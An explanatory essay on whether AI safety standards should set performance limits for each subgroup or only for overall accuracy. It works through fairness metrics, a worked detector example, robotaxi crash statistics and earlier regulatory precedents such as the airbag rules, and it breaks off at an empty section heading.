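# Should AI safety standards set limits for each subgroup or only for overall accuracy?

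## Overall accuracy, group performance and what a safety standard can require

People usually judge an AI system by its *aggregate performance*, a single score for all cases or people together, such as a face recognition system's accuracy or a self-driving car's harm per million miles. A system with a good aggregate score can still perform poorly for a *subgroup*, a part of the affected population that shares a trait such as age, sex, skin tone, language or illness. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, cite a test of five commercial speech recognition systems, all of which made far more word errors for Black speakers than for white ones. Whoever writes a safety standard for AI has to decide whether to set a limit for the average alone or for each subgroup as well.

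### What a safety standard can require

HZN, Croatia's national standards body, defines a standard as a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" that the parties agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. Safety standards deal with harm, and committees drafting them can consult *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Safety is the absence of intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on society's current values.

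A safe product may therefore still injure someone occasionally. The definition does not settle whether a risk that society tolerates on average is still tolerable when most of it falls on one group. However, the guide tells assessors to estimate the risk to "the affected user group" and to give special thought to vulnerable consumers, meaning those at greater risk because of age, literacy, or physical or mental condition.

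A standard can require a measurement, a report or a pass mark, and it helps to distinguish the three. The guide gives the example of a mobile machine that must stop within a set distance when travelling at 20 km/h. A measurement requirement would specify how to run the braking test, a reporting requirement would oblige the maker to disclose the result to buyers or a regulator, and the pass mark would be the maximum stopping distance in metres.

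ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2021), a technical report on bias in AI systems, describes ways to measure bias. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the part of a series on biometric testing (biometrics is the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice) that deals with demographic groups, sets requirements for estimating and reporting how error rates, failed enrolments and processing times vary between groups, including the statistical uncertainty. Medicine has a similar reporting requirement. As Barocas and colleagues note, the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be broken down by race, gender and age. This requirement does not mean that a drug must work equally well in every group.

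The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry body's certification rules for sign-in technology, is a good example of how pass marks work. Depending on the certification level, a fingerprint or face sensor must wrongly reject its owner in fewer than 7% or 5% of transactions and wrongly accept a stranger in fewer than 1% or 0.01%. The laboratory pools all the relevant test transactions to compute each rate. The limits apply to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, which leaves a margin for sampling error.

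### False positives and false negatives

Those two FIDO limits exist because a system that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a yes where the truth is no, and a *false negative* is a no where the truth is yes. In face recognition, a false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. *FRTE Demographics*, a set of test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), breaks down false positives by age, sex and race, and reports that they differ between groups even when image quality is good.

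The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses. The detection rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that the system detects, so a system with a false negative rate of 10% has a detection rate of 90%.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, counts false positives and false negatives equally, although their consequences can be very different. In police use, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion, while a false negative lets a suspect go unrecognised. Accuracy also doesn't show how often each error occurs or how the rates differ between groups. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (Alsayed, 2026) describes a classifier with an overall accuracy of 75.47%. Its false positive rate was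 28% overall but ranged from 25% in one age group to 46% in another. Its false negative rate varied even more, from 11% to almost 50%.

Reporting accuracy by group only partly solves the problem, because accuracy within a group still combines results for people who have a condition and people who don't. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) lists results for the subgroups that its search method found in medical data. For men with a high body mass index, the model was right 89% of the time, but its sensitivity was 10%, give or take 10 points, so it missed most of those who had the condition. Accuracy was still high because few of the men had it (roughly 7 in 100, working backwards from the averages) and the model correctly cleared 95% of the rest. A standard requiring at least 85% accuracy in every group would have passed this model for these men.

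A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the condition or trait being predicted. When the base rate is low, a system can achieve high accuracy by predicting "no" for nearly everyone.

### How low can one group's accuracy go?

With two groups, A and B, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy in each:

overall accuracy = (A's share of cases × accuracy for A) + (B's share of cases × accuracy for B)

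Overall accuracy depends mostly on the larger group. Suppose group B makes up 10% of cases, group A makes up the rest, and the system is right 95% of the time overall. Out of 10,000 cases, there are 500 errors. In the worst case for B, all 500 fall among its 1,000 members, and the system is right for only half of them. In the best case for B, all 500 fall in A, and the system is right for everyone in B and 94.4% of A. An overall accuracy of 95% is therefore consistent with any accuracy for B from 50% to 100%.

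The worst case has a simple general form:

lowest possible accuracy for B = 1 − (overall error rate ÷ B's share of cases)

With 95% accuracy overall, a group that makes up half of all cases must have at least 90% accuracy, and a group that makes up a fifth must have at least 75%. A group that makes up 5% or less could have an accuracy of zero. Barocas and colleagues give the limiting case, in which all 90 data points from group A are classified correctly and all 10 from group B are classified wrongly, for an aggregate accuracy of 90%.

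A standard could try to protect small groups by raising the overall pass mark. To guarantee 85% accuracy for a group with a tenth of the cases, it would have to require 98.5% accuracy overall. For a group with a hundredth of the cases, it would have to require 99.85%. Combining traits easily produces groups that small. If one person in ten has trait X, one in ten has trait Y, and the traits are independent, one in a hundred has both. Error rates can also be higher for people with both traits. The *Gender Shades* study, which Barocas and colleagues describe, found that three commercial gender classifiers had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall.

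These are worst cases. Real systems seldom concentrate every error in one group, and the formula is not evidence that a particular system does. It only shows how much an overall score can rule out.

Some averages limit subgroup errors even less than overall accuracy does. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models that stand in for human survey respondents. Researchers usually check these models by comparing the simulated average with the real one, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model overstates support for a policy by 10 points among young people and understates it by 10 points among an equal number of older people, it gets the population average exactly right but is wrong about both groups. Errors can't cancel this way in overall accuracy, because every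 wrong answer lowers the score.

### The measures

The mildest remedy is *disaggregated evaluation*, reporting a system's performance separately for each subgroup without requiring any particular result. Kutzner and colleagues recommend fixing the list of subgroups before looking at the data and reporting the figure for the worst-served group beside the average. A raw gap still needs interpretation, because one group may have harder cases than another. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) therefore includes comparisons that weight the subgroups to give them the same mix of cases.

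A standard can set a *group minimum*, which requires performance for every subgroup to reach a fixed level, such as a detection rate of 85%.

In driving, the usual baseline is the level of risk before the system was introduced. A system meets the test of *positive risk balance* if it causes no more harm overall than what it replaces, usually human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a German government ethics commission of 2017, which held that licensing automated vehicles was unjustifiable without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The equivalent test for groups is the *no-risk-transfer rule*, which forbids a system from putting any identifiable group at substantially more risk than before its introduction. In an example Koopman and Widen borrow from another researcher,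 Goodall, a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians passes the first test, because it saves 900 lives on balance, but fails the second, because it moves risk onto pedestrians. Some versions of the rule are stricter. Koopman (2024), in a set of slides, states it as avoiding any increase in any group's risk.

Other pass marks compare groups with each other, regardless of the level of performance. *Performance parity* requires the difference in performance between subgroups to stay within a set tolerance. For more than two groups, a common measure of the difference, described by Alsayed, is the highest value minus the lowest. By this measure, his classifier's miss rates differed by 38 points across age groups.

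Parity can apply to quite different quantities, though, and research on algorithmic fairness has produced a definition for each. Three come up constantly:

- *Demographic parity* requires the system to select or flag each group at the same rate, whatever its share of true cases.
- *Equalised odds* requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in each group.
- *Predictive parity* requires a positive result to be equally likely to be correct in each group.

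If a disease affects 20% of men and 10% of women, a perfect screening test flags those same percentages and so violates demographic parity. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states that, in general, demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor when base rates differ. The measure makes more sense when a system hands out something desirable, such as job interviews, and the recorded "true cases" may not be a fair guide to who deserves it.

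Equalised odds compares error rates instead. If the test misses one sick man in ten, it must also miss one sick woman in ten, and it must give false alarms to healthy men and healthy women at the same rate. Predictive parity compares how often positive results are correct. If 70 of every 100 men with a positive result are ill, then 70 of every 100 women with a positive result must be ill too. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on the design of experiments, reports that healthcare increasingly prioritises predictive parity. The paper also defines *equal opportunity*, a weaker version of equalised odds that compares only detection rates and ignores false alarms. When base rates differ, these requirements generally conflict for any imperfect system, so a standard that demands parity must specify which kind.

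Any parity requirement also leaves room for *levelling down*: reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

### One detector, three pass marks

Suppose a detector has to find 9,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Every case contains a person, so the only possible error is a miss, and accuracy equals the detection rate. (A real standard would have to limit false alarms too.) The developer can build four versions. A regulator is considering three pass marks: at least 93% detection overall, at least 85% in each group, or a gap between the groups of at most 5 percentage points.

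| Version | A detected | B detected | Overall | People missed (A + B) | At least 93% overall | At least 85% in each group | Gap of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 77% | 95.0% | 500 (270 + 230) | pass | fail | fail |
| 2 | 94% | 86% | 93.2% | 680 (540 + 140) | pass | pass | fail |
| 3 | 80% | 77% | 79.7% | 2,030 (1,800 + 230) | fail | fail | pass |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 89.8% | 1,020 (900 + 120) | fail | pass | pass |

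Version 1 misses the fewest people and passes only the overall test. Version 2 finds 90 more people in group B than Version 1 but misses 270 more in group A. It still passes the overall test and also meets the group minimum. Version 4 finds another 20 people in group B but misses another 360 in group A, so it passes the parity test but fails the overall one.

Version 3 is a case of levelling down. It finds 770 people in group B, the same number as Version 1, but misses 1,530 more people in group A. Its gap between the groups is 3 points, compared with 20 for Version 1, so it passes the parity test but fails the other two tests.

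None of the four versions meets all three requirements, although meeting them all is mathematically possible. A detector that found 94% of A and 90% of B would do so, scoring 93.6% overall with a gap of 4 points. The developer in this example does not yet know how to build such a detector.

Overall accuracy also depends on each group's share of the people tested. If the test included 5,000 people from each group, the same four versions would score 87%, 90%, 78.5% and 89% overall. All four would fail the 93% test, and Version 2 would have the highest score instead of Version 1. The results of the other two tests would not change, because neither uses the groups' shares.

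Positive risk balance and the no-risk-transfer rule also depend on how well people fared before. Suppose human lookouts used to find 85% of each group, and so missed 1,500 people in all. Version 1 cuts the total to 500 and easily achieves a positive risk balance, but it misses 80 more people in group B than the lookouts did, so a no-risk-transfer rule would probably exclude it. If the lookouts had found only 75% of group B, Version 1 would be an improvement for both groups and would satisfy the no-risk-transfer rule, but it would still fall short of the 85% group minimum.

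### Four views

Some people think a safety standard should limit the total harm a system does, however that harm is spread. Others think no overall gain can justify leaving any group below a minimum level of safety. Supporters of parity want a system to perform about equally well for every group, so that no group bears more than its share of the errors. Others would keep fairness out of safety standards and leave it to other rules and institutions.

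## The view that overall harm is the right test

On this view, a safety standard exists to reduce injuries, and an injury is equally bad whoever suffers it. In the previous section's example, switching from Version 1 of the detector to Version 2 would find 90 more people in group B and miss 270 more in group A. If a car hits everyone the detector misses, the switch injures 180 more people overall, so it is hard to call Version 2 safer. A regulator who required the switch would have to explain to the 270 people in group A why their injuries mattered less.

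Someone who holds this view can still care a great deal about group B. In Version 1, B makes up a tenth of the people but 46% of the misses, so a developer who wants to cut the total has good reason to start with B. But someone who holds this view would not accept a change that improves B's figures and causes more injuries overall.

The total number of people injured also doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the population. With subgroup limits, somebody has to choose the groups, because a system might meet a minimum for every age group but not for every skin tone.

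### Choosing without knowing your own group

The economist John Harsanyi gave this way of thinking its best-known defence in papers of 1953 and 1955. He asked which rules people would choose for a society if they had an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in it. They couldn't favour their own group, because they wouldn't know which it was. Harsanyi argued that rational people in this position would pick the rules with the highest expected welfare, which is simply the average:

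expected welfare = (welfare of person 1 + ... + welfare of person n) ÷ n

Someone choosing a detector this way has a 90% chance of landing in group A and a 10% chance of landing in group B. The chance that the detector misses them is:

- Version 1: (0.9 × 3%) + (0.1 × 23%) = 5.0%
- Version 2: (0.9 × 6%) + (0.1 × 14%) = 6.8%

They should therefore choose Version 1, however cautious they are. A cautious person may turn down a gamble with a better average if it could leave them very badly off, but here the only outcomes are a detection and a miss. If a miss is equally bad in either group, anyone who follows expected utility theory (the standard account of rational choice under risk) wants the lower chance of a miss. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in this position would protect whoever was worst off. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that anyone who always guarded against the worst outcome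 could never cross a street.

The argument's weaker point is that real people know their group. A member of group B has a 23% chance of a miss with Version 1 and 14% with Version 2, and so has a reason to prefer Version 2. Someone who favours minimising total harm could answer that everyone is in the losing group for some products and the winning group for others, so minimising it each time leaves nearly everyone better off in the long run. This works only if the same people don't keep losing, and the speech recognition and gender classification tests in the previous section suggest that sometimes they do.

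### The cost of waiting

A standard with more conditions takes longer to meet, and people go on getting hurt in the meantime. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, put US road deaths in 2024 at 39,345. If a driving system in every vehicle cut deaths by a tenth, each year of delay would mean roughly 3,900 more deaths.

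No system reaches every vehicle at once, so a delay does much less harm at first. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would have produced about three deaths over that distance. Most of the harm comes later, if a late start also slows the expansion. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the question, cites a study in which the RAND Corporation found that releasing a system only marginally better than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one.

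Airbags are a real example of this trade-off. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, cite estimates that airbag deployments had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017. Early designs were dangerous for some occupants, such as people sitting out of position. A strict no-risk-transfer rule could have kept airbags out of cars until engineers had solved that problem. Engineers later reduced the danger, so the case supports releasing a beneficial technology early, but it doesn't support leaving a known danger to some people unfixed.

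### How positive risk balance works

In driving, the overall test is called positive risk balance. The University of York, summarising the German ethics report behind the idea, says that an automated vehicle may do slightly worse than a human in some cases as long as the overall balance is positive. For example, a car could be worse at one kind of junction if it were sufficiently better elsewhere.

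The usual calculation compares crashes per mile:

rate ratio = (automated vehicles' crashes ÷ their miles) ÷ (human drivers' crashes ÷ their miles)

A ratio of 0.5 means half as many crashes over the same distance. But the raw counts aren't comparable, for several reasons.

One problem in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is that their crashes are reported differently. Until 2025, US rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, including scrapes that nobody would take to the police. Human drivers report far less. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. To make the comparison fairer, researchers can discard the minor robotaxi crashes, add an estimate of the missing human ones, or look only at outcomes that are less likely to go unreported, such as airbag deployments.

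The comparison also depends on the unit. In 2022, the US had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because the average crash in police data involves 1.8 vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

Where the cars drive also affects the comparison. Scanlon and colleagues describe a robotaxi fleet in San Francisco that began in areas with crash rates below the county average. After the commercial launch, it drove more in dense districts, and the human crash rate in the areas it served rose to over 30% above the county's. Comparing the fleet with the county average would have overstated its safety at first and understated it later. Waymo now weights the human rate in each part of a city by the miles its cars drive there.

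Finally, someone has to decide which human drivers to compare with. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. UK law sets a higher standard, at least the safety of a "careful and competent" driver. However, the UK Department for Transport says consultation and research have shown that this term lacks a clear definition. The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is also hard to compute, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

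### What the robotaxi data show

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion miles driven by humans. It excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

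The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for a comparison. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human rate was 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

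The difference varied by type of crash and by city. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, had 61% fewer side-on and angled collisions, and had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates (0.35 to 1.03) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

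Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance but include only crashes with a reported injury. The table compares the two sources.

| Crashes involving | Crashes in Teoh and colleagues | Ratio to human rate (95% interval) | Injury crashes in Waymo's data | Injury crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 7 | 93 |
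| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 9 | 65 |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 8 | 43 |

The middle column shows why supporters of the overall test value a pooled figure. The result for everyone is clear, while the result for cyclists is compatible with anything from 62% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many. When the human data are this plentiful, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on *n*, the number of robotaxi crashes. The interval runs roughly from the ratio divided by e^(1.96/√n) to the ratio multiplied by that factor, which is 1.3 for 64 crashes, 3.1 for three and 7.1 for one.

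The same formula shows how much driving is needed to collect enough evidence. If a car really crashes half as often as human drivers, about eight crashes must occur before the interval falls below 1. At the human rates in the study, that takes about 4 million miles for crashes of all kinds and about 320 million miles for crashes with cyclists. Jonathan Adkins, head of the US Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that these technologies should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles". He was objecting to verdicts based on single incidents and viral videos, not to subgroup limits, but small subgroups raise the same problem of judging from a handful of crashes.

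The uncertainty about cyclists shrinks with more miles. There were nine injury crashes against an expected 65, a reduction of 86%, and the formula gives an interval of about 0.07 to 0.27 for the ratio of actual to expected crashes, ignoring any error in the human benchmark. The good average doesn't seem to hide an increase in injuries for these three kinds of road user. But the figures don't separate children from adults or darker-skinned people from lighter-skinned people, and researchers have found detection gaps between such groups.

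Neither source also gives a separate injury rate for people inside the car. Both record the worst injury to anyone in the crash, and the federal reports don't say how many people were hurt. Empty cars complicate the comparison too, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody in them, while a human-driven car always has at least one person. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) looked at all companies' driverless crashes that involved a tow, an airbag or a significant injury. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. Among driverless cars with people on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

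If only total harm matters, an empty car that injures nobody is a benefit, unless robotaxis add traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If half the miles in Teoh and colleagues' study were also empty, the cars had about 2.6 crashes for every million miles with a passenger, which is 37% below the human rate, rather than the 68% found when all miles are counted. Whoever writes a standard would have to choose whether to measure harm per mile driven or per mile of useful travel.

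The choice of human benchmark makes an even larger difference. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Teoh and colleagues used police reports for the wider urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injuries and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is about half of the lower benchmark, so it is below the human rate on either estimate.

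It is still unclear whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The study's 50 million miles included no fatal crash, but human drivers would have been in only about one over that distance.

### When the mix of people changes

The main technical objection to an overall score is that, as the detector example showed, it changes with the mix of people in the test. Version 1 scores 95% when B makes up 10% of the cases but 91% when B makes up 30%. If *s* is B's share of the cases, the overall scores in per cent are:

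- Version 1: 97 − 20*s*
- Version 2: 94 − 8*s*

With a pass mark of 93%, Version 1 passes only if B makes up at most a fifth of the test. Version 2 scores higher once B's share exceeds a quarter. Two honest laboratories whose tests include different shares of B could therefore disagree about which detector is safer, and a dishonest developer could pass by testing on easy cases.

Supporters of the overall test reply that the laboratory should measure the detection rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of the population that the system will serve. Waymo adjusts for city districts in the same way. Even a regulator who cares only about the total therefore needs separate results for each group.

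The test should also weight errors by severity. A collision that bruises a healthy adult may kill a frail older person, so a miss in one group can do more harm than a miss in another. Suppose a miss in group B does *k* times as much harm as a miss in group A. Version 2 then causes less total harm than Version 1 whenever

*k* > (1 − *s*) ÷ 3*s*

If B makes up 10% of the population, Version 2 causes less total harm when a miss in B is more than three times as harmful as a miss outside B. So judging by total harm can favour the version that does better for the smaller group, even without a separate principle of fairness.

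These corrections need information that a standards committee may not have. The population served can change after certification, as it did for the San Francisco fleet, and a product can then fall below the pass mark even though its software has not changed. To set severity weights, someone must decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death, and that decision may determine whether a system that trades one kind of injury for another passes. The weights also do not help a member of group B, whom Version 1 still misses 23 times in 100. Koopman and Widen therefore treat positive risk balance as one criterion among several, alongside limits on shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

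## The view that every group must reach a minimum

People who hold this view would reject Version 1 of the detector because it misses members of group B too often. They want every group to be safe enough, even if B is less safe than A.

"Safe enough" can mean that every group reaches a fixed level of safety (a group minimum) or that no group becomes substantially less safe than it was before the system was introduced (a no-risk-transfer rule).

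### A fixed level, or no worse than before

A system can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a regulator caps each group's risk of serious road injury at 40 per 100,000 people a year, and two driving systems apply for approval. The table counts each person once.

| Serious injuries per 100,000 people a year | Human drivers | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (80% of the population) | 30 | 10 | 25 |
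| Children (19%) | 20 | 35 | 18 |
| Wheelchair users (1%) | 90 | 38 | 60 |
| Everyone | 28.7 | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| At most 40 in each group | fail | pass | fail |
| No group worse off than before | – | fail | pass |

System X nearly halves injuries and keeps every group under the cap, but it raises children's risk by 75%. System Y makes every group safer and still leaves wheelchair users well above the cap. A regulator could apply both tests at once:

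highest permitted risk for a group = the lower of the fixed cap and the group's risk before the system

That would allow 30 for adults, 20 for children and 40 for wheelchair users, and neither system would pass.

The no-risk-transfer rule doesn't require anyone to invent a number, but it preserves any existing unfairness. Children in the table get strict protection because they were already fairly safe, while wheelchair users are assured only that their risk won't exceed 90. The rule can also protect people who need it least. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), written by 14 experts advising the European Commission, recommended that no category of road user, including vehicle passengers, should face more risk than under conventional driving. A car that spared many pedestrians but made its passengers slightly less safe than they are today would violate that recommendation.

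The experts applied their rule to every new model and software update separately, and refused to let cleaner air or lighter traffic compensate for extra injuries. They also went beyond the rule. For example, if cyclists suffer a larger share of deaths than their share of time on the road, regulators could require makers to show how their vehicles reduce that disparity. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) kept closer to the basic rule, recommending a British safety standard under which automated vehicles would cause fewer deaths and injuries overall than human drivers, without greater risk to any identifiable group of road users.

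### Koopman's argument against a single number

The engineer Phil Koopman has argued at length for rules that set a minimum for every group. His *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 are children in marked crosswalks in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Koopman expects the public to care much more about the children than about the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks the public would be right to. Human drivers now kill fewer than 10,000 pedestrians a year (7,522 in 2022), and only a small fraction of those are schoolchildren.

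The example is vivid partly because it combines several things that people object to. The victims are children, the cars are breaking the law, and all the deaths have one cause, which engineers ought to be able to fix. Someone who recoils from it may be reacting to the red lights and not to the distribution of the deaths. Koopman has another example without this problem, in which affluent robotaxi passengers face no risk but the risk to pedestrians, who can't afford the ride, triples. If only pedestrians died, there would be about 22,600 deaths a year, far fewer than now. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest a similar case in which total deaths halve and pedestrian deaths double. On current US figures, pedestrians would then make up about three-quarters of the dead, up from about a fifth today.

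Koopman uses the term *risk hot spot* for a pattern of incidents that share a characteristic, such as a vulnerable group of victims, a broken traffic rule, a specific design flaw, a failure to slow down near a playground, or repeated stopping where fire engines need to pass. He points out that robotaxi companies already think this way about human drivers, because they advertise that computers don't drive drunk or distracted.

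Hot spots are harder to identify in practice than in a thought experiment. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department were around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. But the Tenderloin has some of the city's heaviest emergency traffic, so robotaxis would get in the way there more often even if they drove equally well everywhere. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman discusses a Waymo car that struck a child near a Santa Monica elementary school in January 2026, causing a minor injury. The crash resembles his thought experiment, but a single crash isn't enough to establish a pattern.

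Much of Koopman's argument is a prediction about what the public will accept, and the public can be wrong. A supporter of the overall test would say that the 30,000 survivors matter just as much even though nobody can identify them. Koopman accepts that his approach may save somewhat fewer lives at first. More fundamentally, he objects to reducing safety to one number, because any weighting of passengers against pedestrians, or of adults against children, allows the safety of some people to outweigh the safety of others.

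He borrows an alternative from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it *satisficing*: set a threshold for each thing that matters and accept any design that meets them all. People in a sealed room need both air and water, and extra air doesn't make up for a lack of water. Koopman's thresholds for automated vehicles are:

- no more harm overall than comparable human drivers cause (positive risk balance)
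- crash avoidance as good as a competent professional driver's
- no substantial increase in risk for an identifiable group of road users
- no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- obedience to traffic rules, apart from justified exceptions
- no driving that could cost a human their licence
- conformity with industry standards for safety and security
- no extra harm across the transport system, for instance by drawing passengers away from buses

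Koopman and Widen would include this approach in the definition of safety. ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen would instead call a system acceptable when its developer has shown, with a structured argument and evidence, that it meets every safety constraint.

None of Koopman's eight thresholds is a fixed group minimum. Only one concerns groups, a rule against transferring risk, and he would accept System Y under that rule even though wheelchair users would remain twice as likely as anyone else to suffer a serious injury.

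### How older safety rules treat groups

Regulators faced the same choice long before automated vehicles. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines a limit on individual risk with tests of total harm. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), an activity is normally unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, or a member of the public more than 1 in 10,000. Below those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of another precaution is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE usually requires nothing further once the risk is under one in a million a year. For major industrial sites, it also says that an accident killing 50 or more people should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. In 2025, HSE said it was republishing the framework online and did not intend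 to change its principles.

Koopman's thought experiment shows that some people's risk can exceed an individual limit even when the average risk is well within it. In a population of about 340 million Americans, a fall from 40,000 deaths a year to 10,000 would cut the average annual risk from 1 in 8,500 to 1 in 34,000, well within HSE's limit for the public of 1 in 10,000. But if all 10,000 deaths were among the country's 54 million or so schoolchildren, their risk would be about 1 in 5,400, nearly twice the limit.

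HSE can't assess everyone separately, so it uses "hypothetical persons", such as the person most exposed to a hazard. For people living near a nuclear plant, assessors construct three, with habits that would give them the highest realistic doses from different sources. In practice, the limit works as a group minimum. It is not the same for every group, since workers may face ten times the risk allowed for the public. HSE also doesn't forbid moving risk from one group to another. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note HSE has since withdrawn, inspectors were to subtract from a measure's benefits any risk it moved onto other people. Storing a chemical in drums instead of a large tank, for example, protects the neighbours but endangers the workers who change the drums.

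Airbags are the closest precedent for AI, because a regulator changed the rules after a product that saved many lives overall had killed people in particular groups. The original US crash test used a dummy the size of an average man. By April 2000, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that airbags had saved more than 5,000 people and had confirmed 158 deaths caused by them: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. Many of the drivers were short women who sat close to the wheel. Airbags probably killed more children than they saved. Elisa Braver and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 1997 that passenger airbags cut front-seat passengers' deaths in frontal crashes by 18%, but that children under ten were 34% more likely to die.

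Congress ordered NHTSA in 1998 to improve protection for people of different sizes while minimising the danger from airbags to children. NHTSA's 2000 rule required carmakers to test with additional dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old. Each dummy has its own injury limits, and a carmaker can meet the requirements for children with an airbag that switches itself off or one that inflates gently. The rule therefore sets a minimum for each group, but it doesn't limit the gap between a man's risk and a child's, or compare either risk with the risk in a car without airbags.

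The change may have involved a trade-off, because NHTSA also lowered the top speed of the crash test for unbelted dummies from 30 to 25 miles per hour. It did so partly because a harder test might have pushed carmakers towards more forceful airbags. The campaign group Public Citizen argued in court that the lower speed would weaken protection in severe crashes, but it lost in 2004.

US rules on child-resistant packaging set separate minimums for young children, who must be kept out, and older adults, who must be able to get in. In tests, at least 85% of a panel of children aged 42 to 51 months must fail to open the package within five minutes, and at least 80% must still have failed after a demonstration and five more minutes. At least 90% of a panel of adults aged 50 to 70 must manage to open and close it. An average of the two results would not show whether a package met both minimums.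 A package that keeps out 85% of children and opens for 90% of older adults averages 87.5%, but so does one that keeps out only 75% of children and opens for every adult.

Until the 1990s, the adult panel that tested child-resistant caps consisted of people aged 18 to 45. The Consumer Product Safety Commission replaced them with older people because those who struggled with the caps often left them off, endangering visiting grandchildren. The minimum for older people therefore also protected children.

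American air-quality law uses a single limit for everyone but sets it with the most vulnerable in mind. The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Senate committee behind it said this meant protecting sensitive groups, such as people with asthma. In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency set a one-hour limit for sulphur dioxide of 75 parts per billion. It relied heavily on experiments in which some people with asthma had trouble breathing after exercising for five to ten minutes in air with 200 parts per billion. Healthy adults could have tolerated a higher concentration. The limit gives people with asthma a minimum level of protection, although they remain at greater risk than others breathing the same air.

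All four precedents therefore contain some kind of minimum, and none requires parity or forbids every transfer of risk. They show that regulators can write and enforce such rules, but whether regulators should do so is a moral question.

### Having enough and being worst off

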